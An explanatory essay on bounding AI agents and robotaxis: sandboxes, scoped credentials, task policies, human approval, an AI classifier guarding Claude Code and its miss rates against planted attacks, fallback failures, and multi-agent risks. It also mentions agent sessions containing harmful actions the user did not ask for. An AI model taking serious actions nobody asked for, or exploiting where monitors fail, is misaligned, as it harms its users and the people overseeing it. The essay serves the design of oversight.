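How strict the boundary should be also depends on the user. Anthropic's chat service runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, where it has no access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on the machines of software developers, who can usually judge an unfamiliar command, so its sandbox lets them make exceptions. Cowork's users mostly can't, so Anthropic runs the code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds only the folders the user has chosen. It recommends giving such users a boundary with no exceptions. Lena is closer to this group, since she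 knows when her meeting is but probably couldn't tell whether a line of code is safe.

Isolation has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. The virtual machine also keeps out companies' security monitoring software, so administrators have to read Cowork's records after the event. The isolation software may itself contain mistakes. Anthropic has found long-established isolation software dependable and the parts it wrote itself weaker. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because normal use doesn't reveal an unwanted way in.

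### Credentials that run out

When an agent uses a credential, the service receiving its requests checks each one against that credential. The company could give Lena's agent a token that permits one flight booking on her account, up to 600 euros, and expires at midnight. If a fault keeps the agent running into the following week, its requests fail, even if the company never anticipated that fault.

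Anthropic limits the agent's credentials in two products. In the web version of Claude Code, the developer's real credentials for the code repository never enter the sandbox. The agent holds a narrower credential, and Anthropic's proxy attaches the real one only after checking the narrower one and confirming that the change is going to the agreed branch. Cowork receives a token for each session, and revoking it does not affect the user's own access.

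A token limits the agent's authority and time but doesn't ensure that a permitted action is a good idea, so the agent could still book a 590-euro flight to Lisbon on the wrong day. Expiry can also interrupt useful work. If the token runs out after the agent books the flight but before it books the hotel, Lena is left with a flight and nowhere to stay. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma in 1975 for an owner who withdraws access to a file that somebody is using. Letting the user finish may expose the information, and cutting him off may badly disrupt his work. They thought rules for changing permissions mattered at least as much as the permissions themselves.

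### The problem of grain

Most of these checks look at a resource, such as a tool, an address or a folder, and not at what passes through it. Write *r*(*a*) for the resource that an action *a* uses, and *L* for the allowlist. The check is then

allow *a* if *r*(*a*) is in *L*.

Two actions that use the same resource are always either both allowed or both blocked. If airlines fly from Hamburg to 120 destinations on each of 365 days, permission to book outbound flights covers 120 × 365 = 43,800 combinations of destination and date, but Lena's task needs only one of them.

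The same problem applies to what the agent reads. Even if its allowlist contains only three addresses, an approved hotel site can show it any text, so a short allowlist does not limit the agent to a few situations. Anthropic now regards an allowed address as a "capability grant", because allowing it gives the agent every function available there. It also warns that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data", where a connector is a tool that links an agent to an outside service.

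One remedy is to check the route, date and price as well as the tool, which could cut the 43,800 combinations to one. But if Lena's meeting moves to 19 May, or she resigns, the one permitted booking is wrong even though its route, date and price have not changed. Finer rules limit the agent's actions but not the circumstances in which it acts. They are still worth having because, like the refund agent's 100-dollar limit, they keep the damage from a mistake small.

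Another remedy is to attach limits to information so that they stay with it as it moves. The agent might be allowed to send Lena's passport number to the airline but not to a hotel. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and knew of few systems that did it, all incomplete. One of them gave every new file the highest secrecy level among the files it drew on.

Such systems are still rare outside research. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Eight papers proposed labels for data, tools or agents, but no product or plugin offered them to users. One of the eight, CaMeL, checks before every tool call what each piece of data may be used for. It achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. Companies have not adopted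 even the proposals that require much less effort from users. The survey therefore suggests that most people don't naturally think of data as trusted or untrusted, though they readily judge whether an action is risky.

### Policies for a single task

How specific a rule can be depends largely on who or what writes it. A company can write general rules once for all trips, but only something that knows Lena's request can write a policy for this trip. In the table, the tool list permits flight bookings. The argument rule adds that a ticket must be in economy class and cost at most 600 euros. The task policy permits one booking, for Lena, from Hamburg to Lisbon, on the two dates she gave and within her budget.

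| Action | Tool list | Argument rule | Task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the flights Lena asked for, at 420 euros | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay an invoice by bank transfer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Book business class at 1,900 euros | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Book the right route a week late | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Book the same trip a second time | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
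| Fly out on 11 May because of a strike on the 12th | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Book the flights Lena asked for after her meeting has moved | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The task policy stops two mistakes that the argument rule allows. It also stops the agent from avoiding the strike, which Lena would probably have wanted it to do. Nothing in the table catches the moved meeting.

Researchers have designed several small languages for such rules. A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. For Lena's trip, the trigger could be that the agent is about to book a flight, the condition that the price exceeds 600 euros, and the response that the software asks her first. The response can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. Such a rule restricts only the events it names, so a fail-safe default requires another rule for everything else. *AgentSpec*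 has been implemented for programs that run code, for robots and for automated driving.

*Progent* (2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and a rule can also specify what happens instead when it blocks a call. The developer routes the agent's tool calls through these rules, adds general policies that apply to every task, and has a language model write further policies from the user's request. While the agent works, a model can update the restrictions if it judges that a tool result requires it. After reading about the strike, it could extend the permitted dates to 11 May. But it could also loosen a restriction by mistake, so the boundary becomes only as reliable as the model's judgement of what the agent has just read.

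*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) finds two further limits in Progent. Its rules cover tool calls but not the text the agent writes. If the agent wrongly tells Lena that the airport train runs all night, no rule applies. Progent's guarantees also depend on people writing correct and complete policies. Its designers supply one program that checks the types of values in a policy and another that finds overlapping conditions. These can catch a malformed rule, but a missing rule about strikes leaves an unruled case that people have to notice.

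A third design, Conseca, comes from a 2025 paper by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian subtitled "A policy for every purpose". Wang and colleagues classify it as a design in which a language model drafts a policy for the current context and a person reviews it. Lena could read a policy with a route, two dates and a price, but she would have much more trouble with one for a month-long tour of suppliers in six countries.

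Published tests of these systems measure different things. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of the cases with agents that run code. But when a language model wrote the AgentSpec rules, it produced only 70.96% of the ones needed, according to Wang and colleagues. If a task needed five rules and the model found each independently with that probability, it would find all five in about 18% of cases. Another system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of events, and Bensalem and colleagues report that it achieved perfect conformance on tests that simulate a shop and an airline. Conformance means that the agent broke none of the encoded rules, so an agent could conform without getting passengers the trips they wanted.

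Fewer figures exist for how much legitimate work a boundary prevents. Wang and colleagues report that RTBAS, which asks the user only about risky actions, prevented every targeted attack in controlled experiments and lost 2% of its usefulness. Such losses grow with the length of the task. If a policy wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, a task of ten calls runs without interruption 90% of the time, and a task of thirty calls 74% of the time. A policy that works for a single booking may therefore be too strict for the supplier tour.

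### What researchers propose and companies ship

In a survey, Wang and colleagues found that limits on what an agent can touch are the most common security measure in products in which people take part. Sixteen of the 21 products had such limits, as did six plugins, but only four of the 59 papers proposed them. By comparison, 15 products asked people for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let people write policies. The survey classifies limits on what an agent can touch along six dimensions.

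| Dimension | Options found |
|---|---|
| What the boundary covers | Tools and commands; files; networks; execution environments; code archives and cloud resources; interfaces to other services and credentials |
| How people define it | Command-line settings; configuration files; administrators' consoles; preset modes; ordinary language; existing systems for managing identity |
| Grain | One switch for everything; each resource; each tool; each parameter of a tool |
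| What enforces it | The application; the framework around the agent; the operating system; a virtual machine or container; the cloud platform |
| Default | Open; partly open; closed; different for different layers |
| Change during a session | None; widening only; widening and narrowing |

Products usually combine two or three layers of enforcement, but the controls are coarse. The survey mentions only one product and one plugin that limit individual parameters. Written policies in products are also mostly coarse. Seven papers proposed rules for single actions or parameters, but only three of the 14 products with policies had them. Lena's company could therefore easily buy a tool list but would probably have to build the task policy itself.

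How strictly software enforces the rules also depends on who may write them. Ordinary users mostly write instructions in plain language and rely on the agent's own model to follow them, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. A developer or an administrator usually has to write the rules that a separate program enforces. Saltzer and Schroeder warned, in their principle of psychological acceptability, that a user who has to translate his wishes into a very different language will make mistakes.

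Boundaries in products also tend to grow. Most products let users widen the limits while working, for instance by choosing "always allow", but Wang and colleagues count only two that support narrowing them. They trace every public incident in their material to open defaults. This fits the principle of fail-safe defaults, but the material includes little information about how many agents with open defaults worked without trouble.

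The survey shows what companies advertised in early 2026 more reliably than it shows what works. It relies on public documentation, and two researchers independently classified only a fifth of the papers and products. Companies copy one another, and a missing feature may just be new, which weakens the survey's argument that the products' similarity is a natural experiment showing the value of human participation. Wang and colleagues found no product that automatically compared an agent's actions with the user's intention, but by August 2026 one of the products they studied did so by default.

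### Asking a person

When an agent reaches its boundary, the software can ask a person whether to let it through. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the term "prescript" for a rule meant to allow human judgement before access is granted.

Claude Code originally asked users before it changed a file or ran most commands. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. In response, Anthropic introduced the sandbox, where the agent works without asking unless it tries to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure safety.

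Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject 39% of them. This may be because plans are written in terms users understand. Lena would notice "fly to Lisbon on 21 May" at once, but might well approve a line of code that books the same flight. Users may also reject a plan simply to ask for a better one.

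Users also set up their agents to interrupt them less. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic puts the share whose rules allow any command at 5%, and the share whose rules are broad enough to amount to nearly the same at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Each "don't ask again" stores the result of a check, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. It also extends the agent's domain to situations in which nobody has tested it, as a month of uneventful answers might have done for the shop's refund agent.

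Anthropic's replacement, which it calls auto mode, sends each action to a classifier model, which blocks those it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment and didn't know which of their behaviours was under study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

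The two checks combined would have done little better than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys where possible, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat the protection. The second key can stop a harmful command only if its holder checks what is being approved.

These results come from a developer testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence also has limitations. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own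 mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions by hand.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested three Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios that used hostile content to try to redirect the agent. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because almost no attacks would be expected to succeed even without it. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, equivalent to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. In a harder test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

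Wang and colleagues argued that a model can't take over a person's judgement here, partly because hostile text can mislead the judging model too and partly because the user's request leaves things out. For the commands in these tests, auto mode's results weaken the first argument. The second still holds, because if Lena hasn't told the agent that her meeting has moved, even a perfect classifier would find the booking consistent with her request.

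A classifier also differs from the other boundaries in that it lets some dangerous commands through. One that blocks 89% of them misses 11%, whereas a token without access to the payroll system can never open it. Anthropic uses both kinds of boundary, applying fixed permission rules before the classifier, except for rules so broad that commands would skip it altogether. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or do it themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

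## What happens when an agent leaves its domain

An allowlist or classifier can block an agent's next action, but this leaves the agent's task unfinished. Vehicle engineers have developed a sequence of steps for this situation, and robotaxis in San Francisco and Texas have since shown where it can fail.

### The sequence in driving

SAE International treats driving, fallback and reaching the minimal risk condition as separate functions, because a system may be capable of one and not another. For example, if a car has a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams, conditions are outside the ODD once the jam clears. The feature has to detect this, send a "request to intervene" to the person in the driver's seat, and be able to keep driving for at least several seconds while she takes over. If the car still works, she can drive on, and she has to bring it to a minimal risk condition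 only if she judges that necessary.

She doesn't have to watch the road while the feature is on, but she has to be receptive, meaning able to notice an alert and respond to it. SAE International compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having listened for it. If she has fallen asleep, nobody performs the fallback. As a last resort, some vehicles then stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as fallback.

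A Level 4 system has to manage the fallback without a human driver. It might leave the active lanes, park on the hard shoulder and call for help. It may also alert a passenger who could drive, but it can't rely on the passenger to respond. Depending on the situation, the minimal risk condition may be a stop in the current lane, a parked car at the roadside or a return to the depot.

A system may operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. Without this rule, a car whose ODD excludes heavy rain would have to stop wherever the rain began, because driving to the hard shoulder would break the limits. The system therefore needs some competence outside its ODD. Engineers can make the fallback easier by restricting it to low speeds, but they still have to test it in the conditions that trigger it.

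Driverless vehicles can also get help without any fallback. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice while the system continues to do all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle may be inside its ODD the whole time.

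### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall notice that November, Cruise acknowledged that the software could make a car pull out of traffic after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

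Leaving the traffic lane is normally a sensible fallback, since a stationary car in the road can cause another crash. But a system chooses its fallback using the same model of its surroundings that may just have proved wrong. Here a collision triggered the manoeuvre, not a change in weather or location, so a perfect check of the ODD's boundary would not have prevented it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Texas slowed down but still drove into an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit, according to ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). According to recall documents quoted by ABC13, the affected vehicles "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), covers up to 3,791 vehicles.

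The software could therefore detect the condition and still respond badly to it. SAE International lists flooded roads among the conditions in which even a Level 5 system, which has no ODD limits, might have to pull over and wait. Waymo tightened its weather limits and refreshed its maps as an interim measure while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In effect, it made the domain smaller because the fallback was unreliable. That keeps more cars away from floods, but a car already on the road when the water rises still needs to respond well.

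### When a whole fleet needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The blackout therefore didn't clearly put them outside their ODD. But the vehicles sometimes ask remote staff to confirm a choice, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some vehicles waited in streets that were already jammed.

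*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the fullest public account. According to figures Waymo disclosed, 829 of its vehicles were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the vehicle eventually drove on. The remaining 4% would be about 64 stoppages, which fits a report from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times.

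Most stoppages ended without anyone moving the car, but a few did serious harm. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation fire had to move another one. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., although Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55. SFMTA warns that its records can't fully separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout, and most emergency calls that day didn't involve robotaxis.

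A company that sizes its remote staff for ordinary days can quickly run short when many vehicles need help at once. Suppose each of the 829 vehicles asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is about seven hours of work per hour, so seven people could just keep up if the questions arrived evenly. If a blackout makes each vehicle ask every five minutes, the company needs 83 people. These rates are invented, and SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each vehicle.

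Vehicles that fail for unrelated reasons rarely need help at the same time, but those that share a cause often do. Adding vehicles can worsen the backlog both by raising more questions and by blocking other vehicles. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to release particular vehicles first, which is difficult for a company that treats each one as independent. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), sees a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

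The ODD could require that help be available, for example that a vehicle's question be answered within 30 seconds. A blackout would then take the whole fleet out of its domain at once, and hundreds of vehicles would need somewhere to park. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of questions. It had introduced them out of caution during its early deployment, when they also worked well enough in smaller outages. It is now giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they proceed more decisively. The drawbacks of this change are hard to judge from outside. Waymo told the state regulator that, without expert review of each stop, it can't be certain whether a vehicle needed the help it received.

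Software agents are at least as exposed to failures with a common cause. If the online shop's payment provider goes down, every conversation about a refund leaves the agent's domain in the same minute, and three staff may find 500 customers waiting. Adding copies of the agent increases the number of conversations that can fail together without adding people to take them over.

### Who takes over from a software agent

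The Agent Reliability Profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks adapt the driving levels and define each autonomy tier partly by who provides the fallback. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or a defined hazard occurs, and a person then takes over. Their example is an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades but passes on any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen. The system itself has to reach, as far as possible, a safe state that the bank has defined and tested, and a person hears about it afterwards. A program that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds has to work this way.

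For T3 systems, Hsu and colleagues locate the risk in the handoff to a person. They propose measuring whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and then to gain competent control, what information the person receives, and what the agent does in the meantime. Unlike a car, a software agent can often wait for hours. But a person who takes over a half-investigated alert may need to redo most of the work, and the suspicious trades may continue in the meantime. They conclude that a well-built T4 system can be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback, which seems right for fast, repetitive decisions with a good safe state.

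Kang and colleagues describe fallback in cyber defence as movement between four control states.

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀, advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve | A response plan that waits for an analyst |
| *s*₁, reversible automated | Act alone if someone can undo the action within a set time | Cutting one computer off from the network |
| *s*₂, high-impact automated | Take actions that people authorise beforehand and review afterwards | Freezing the account that runs a critical service |
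| *s*₃, halt | Nothing beyond a minimal remainder of its authority | An operator's emergency stop |

Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move the agent from one state to another, so it doesn't have to choose between full operation and stopping. If the company's clocks are unreliable, for example, Kang and colleagues would move the agent to *s*₀ or *s*₃ and use milder measures such as slowing down logins. The advisory state is probably this agent's closest equivalent to a parked car, because advice alone changes nothing. But it is only safe if somebody reads the advice, and halting a security agent during a real attack leaves the company less protected.

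The framework requires at least two independent ways to trigger the halt, so that one fault can't disable them all. It also measures oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent in time, which companies would estimate from their own logs. Waymo's experience suggests that an estimate based on ordinary weeks will be too high for a day when every alarm goes off at once.

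Halting the agent does not undo what it has already changed. If it has cut a server off from the network, the server stays cut off until someone reconnects it. To address this, Kang and colleagues separately require every reversible action to have a rollback that staff have rehearsed and timed. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act automatically until it passes a new test.

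### A migration that stops halfway

Suppose the online shop uses an agent to move its customers' store credit from an old system to a new one. For each customer, the agent creates the credit in the new system, clears the old balance and sends an email. The agent's domain requires both systems to be working normally. When it reaches Omar, who has 80 euros of credit, it creates the new credit and sends the command to clear the old balance. The old system crashes before replying.

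The agent is outside its domain and should stop, but stopping may leave Omar with 80 euros in each system. The agent can't tell whether it will, because the old system may have carried out the command before it crashed. Reversing the order of the steps could instead leave him with the money in neither system.

| Design | What a stop in the middle can leave behind |
|---|---|
| Create the new credit, then clear the old one | Omar can spend 160 euros |
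| Clear the old credit, then create the new one | Omar has no credit in either system |
| Create the new credit but lock it, clear the old one, then unlock the new one | Omar can spend his 80 euros or has to wait for them |

The locked version is the nearest equivalent of a hard shoulder. It never duplicates or loses money, and at worst it causes a delay. The shop has to build the lock into the task beforehand, because an agent that discovers the problem at Omar's account can't lock a credit he may already have spent.

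Rollback means returning to the earlier state. In the locked design, the shop can delete the new credit as long as the old one is still there, and Omar never notices. In the first design, deletion works only until he buys a toaster with the new credit. After that, the shop can ask for its money back or accept the loss, but it can't restore the earlier state. This is one reason to set a time limit on rollback, as Kang and colleagues do.

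A checkpoint is a saved record of how far the task has got. It doesn't make the halfway state safer, but without it staff may not know which customers to look at. The shop can also give each command a unique number and have the old system carry out each number only once. When the system returns, the agent can then repeat the command whether or not the first attempt succeeded. If both balances were in the same database, a transaction could go further by making all the changes or none of them. Systems from two suppliers often don't offer a transaction that covers both.

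Some steps can't be undone. The shop can't unsend an email, so the email should come last. Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible and a trade within its cancellation window as partly reversible. If the shop paid out Omar's credit by bank transfer, the agent couldn't return to the start once the money had gone. It would then be safest to go on and clear the old balance.

Whether it goes back or forward, something has to act after the agent has left its domain. Similarly, a car is allowed to drive briefly outside its ODD to reach the hard shoulder. Revoking all the agent's credentials is the simplest way to stop it, but then it can't delete a locked credit either. The shop could give that one power to a small separate program, so that it can clear up while the agent stays suspended.

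Unlike a car, which stops in one place, an agent can stop with parts of its task in different states. If the crash comes after 4,000 of 10,000 customers' balances have moved to the new system, 5,999 are still in the old one and Omar's is in between. Even if every account is safe, the shop's website has to check both systems for credit until somebody decides whether to finish or reverse the migration.

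### Unruled cases that never trigger a fallback

Everything so far depends on detecting that conditions have changed. Suppose instead that both systems work perfectly and the migration finishes. Years ago, the shop gave some customers credit after a complaint and promised them by email that the credit would never expire. The new system cancels all credit after twelve months. Nobody listed such promises in the domain description, and no rule covers them.

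This is an unruled case inside the domain. A program that monitors the boundary would correctly report that each account was inside. No request for help goes out, no rollback starts, and the shop learns of the problem a year later when customers complain. In the earlier count of unruled cases, these customers belong to the part caused by gaps in the rules, which better detection of outside cases would not reduce.

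The Cruise crash was somewhat like this. The software had a response to a side impact, but that response didn't account for a person under the car. The problem during the San Francisco blackout was also partly of this kind. The vehicles had a rule for dark traffic lights, but the company's procedures didn't cope with queries about them from hundreds of vehicles at once.

An ODD exit and a case that no rule covers need different fixes. After an exit that went badly, the shop should improve its detection or its fallback. After an uncovered case, it should write a rule for promised credit or exclude accounts that have it from the migration. Better monitoring of the old boundary would not help with an uncovered case, because the monitor worked correctly.

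A T3 agent might still catch some of these cases, because it may ask for help whenever it is uncertain, even inside its domain. But it would have to read the old email and recognise that the promise matters. Reversibility gives broader protection because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing at the time. If the shop keeps the old records for two years, it can restore the credit after the first complaint, whatever caused the mistake.

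### How well agents recognise the boundary

Hsu and colleagues treat boundary detection as a measurable skill, and an agent's Profile sets out whether it should stop, decline or call a person once it notices the boundary. In their examples, an agent must reach a minimum detection rate before it can be issued a Profile, so one that falls short can't make up for it with a good average on other tasks. They don't state the minimum or report any results. The test in which Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands doesn't measure boundary detection, because a request to the wrong agent is often harmless in itself, and a filter trained to look for danger could easily let it through.

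A detection rate would also mean little without the false alarm rate. Suppose the shop's refund agent receives 8,200 messages a month, 200 of them from outside its domain. If it recognises 80% of those, it correctly passes on 160. If it also mistakenly passes on 5% of the 8,000 ordinary messages, staff receive another 400, and only 29% of all handoffs are necessary. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 67%. Staff who find most handoffs unnecessary will probably start to skim them, and may then miss the message from the woman whose father has died.

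The mix of cases in a test matters for the same reason. If half the test messages are outside the domain, false alarms will seem like much less of a problem than they would be at the shop. Hsu and colleagues also want tests to include delayed human handoffs. Such a test could send the agent 500 out-of-domain requests in ten minutes, with three people to answer them, and record what happens to the customers still waiting.

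## When several agents share a domain

Until now the online shop has had one agent, which handles refunds. Suppose it adds two more, one that sets prices and one that reorders stock. The shop built all three and nobody else's agent can join, so it knows every agent in the system.

Agents can cause a problem together even when each follows its rules and stays within its domain. Suppose the pricing agent, which may cut the price of a slow-selling item by up to 20%, does this to a table lamp. The refund agent has to pay customers the difference when an item gets cheaper within 30 days of purchase, so it pays 400 lamp buyers. The stock agent forecasts demand by subtracting refunds from sales. It counts the 400 payments as returned lamps and cancels the next delivery, just as the lower price starts to attract buyers.

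### Why bounding each agent doesn't bound the group

An agent's domain describes the conditions around it, and in a group those include the other agents' actions. Customers acting on their own would be unlikely to file 400 identical claims in one night. The pricing agent caused those claims, and the refund agent produced the misleading figures that the stock agent used.

Suppose the shop foresaw 20 states for each of its three agents and checked that the rules cope with every one, which takes 60 checks. But at any moment the shop is in a combination of three states, one for each agent, and there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations.

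| Agents | States checked separately | Combinations of two agents | Combinations of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 2,400 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 4,000 | 3,200,000 |

These numbers overstate the problem, because many combinations never occur and most of the others are harmless. If the agents neither influence one another nor share a limited resource, the 60 separate checks are enough. The second condition is easy to overlook. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents with a shared budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 or nothing, and the other $60,000 or nothing. Neither reacts to the other, and either payment alone fits the budget, but if both agents pay at the same time, they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew.

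Joining the agents' rules into one list doesn't help. Each of the shop's three lists covers its agent's 20 states, so together they cover all 8,000 combinations, but only by having every agent do what it would have done alone. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's terms, the joint system has no normative gap, but it has an axiological gap wherever the right answer for one agent depends on what another is doing, because none of the lists has a condition for that.

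This limits how much the shop gains by splitting work into narrow jobs. Each agent's list of rules gets shorter, but the number of combinations between agents grows. Sterling points out that a single agent doing every job would avoid write skew, but still prefers several agents with small roles because a faulty step by one of them can then do less damage.

### Composite domains and composite actions

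Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's agent along four axes in an Agent Reliability Profile, and they extend the scheme to groups of agents. A group's composite domain includes the domains of all its members and the channel between them, including the messages, delegated tasks and credentials sent through it. The bank has to record how the agents connect and who may delegate what to whom. If an agent can contact a second one through a standard protocol, the first agent's Profile also has to cover what the second may do on its behalf.

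A union of three domains with 20 states each contains 60 states, so the definition, read literally, doesn't cover combinations of those states. Hsu and colleagues cover them by requiring tests of the whole system.

Their list of what passes through the channel also leaves out shared records, which matter to the shop. Its three agents never send each other a message, a task or a credential, but they influence one another through the price list and the refund records. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any shared medium as a link between agents, including a file system that both can read and write. They conclude from interviews with companies in several industries that organisations still rarely connect agents on purpose. But agents working for different employees can already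 interact through shared documents, calendars and code. The shop could find such links by listing every record that one agent writes and another reads.

A group can also carry out composite actions, which no single member could perform. In Hsu and colleagues' example, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Suppose the shop pays its suppliers this way. An auditor who reviews each agent's permissions separately finds one agent that can only read invoices, one that can only draft payment orders, and one that can only submit orders it receives. Together they can pay any invoice in the inbox, including a forged one. The submitting agent checks that the order is complete and assumes that another agent has checked the invoice, but none has.

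Hsu and colleagues want the group's Profile to record the class of action that emerges (here, moving funds) and the points in the chain where it can be stopped. The shop might have a person compare the invoice with a delivery note before the last step. Reid and colleagues describe a related failure, the confused deputy, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. They recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action and passing on less authority with each delegation.

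Testing agents individually can also miss faults that they share. Hsu and colleagues note that if a bank builds many agents on one platform, a credential template that grants too much access would affect all of them but would not appear in any of their individual Profiles. This is one of their reasons for giving the platform its own Profile.

### How groups of agents fail

The Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation behind that framework, published an earlier report on agents that a single organisation controls. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and describe six ways such groups fail.

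| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's accepted input |
| Communication failure | Agents misread, omit or lose information when they hand over work |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models go wrong on the same input |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error that they should have checked |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on a wrong assumption about what another knows or is trying to do |
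| Mixed motives | Each agent serves its own goal, and the organisation as a whole does worse |

One of their invented examples shows how an error can cascade past a domain boundary. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then places rush orders, at a premium, for the materials to make 105,000 units. Its own domain check doesn't catch the error, because the number is possible and in the expected format.

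The 2026 framework cites a study in which about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. It also cites a study of a three-agent chain in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so the critic added little protection.

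Having several agents vote may not help much either. If three agents each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, it is wrong 10% of the time. Agents that run on different models are probably less independent than they look. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, they would do so by chance a third of the time.

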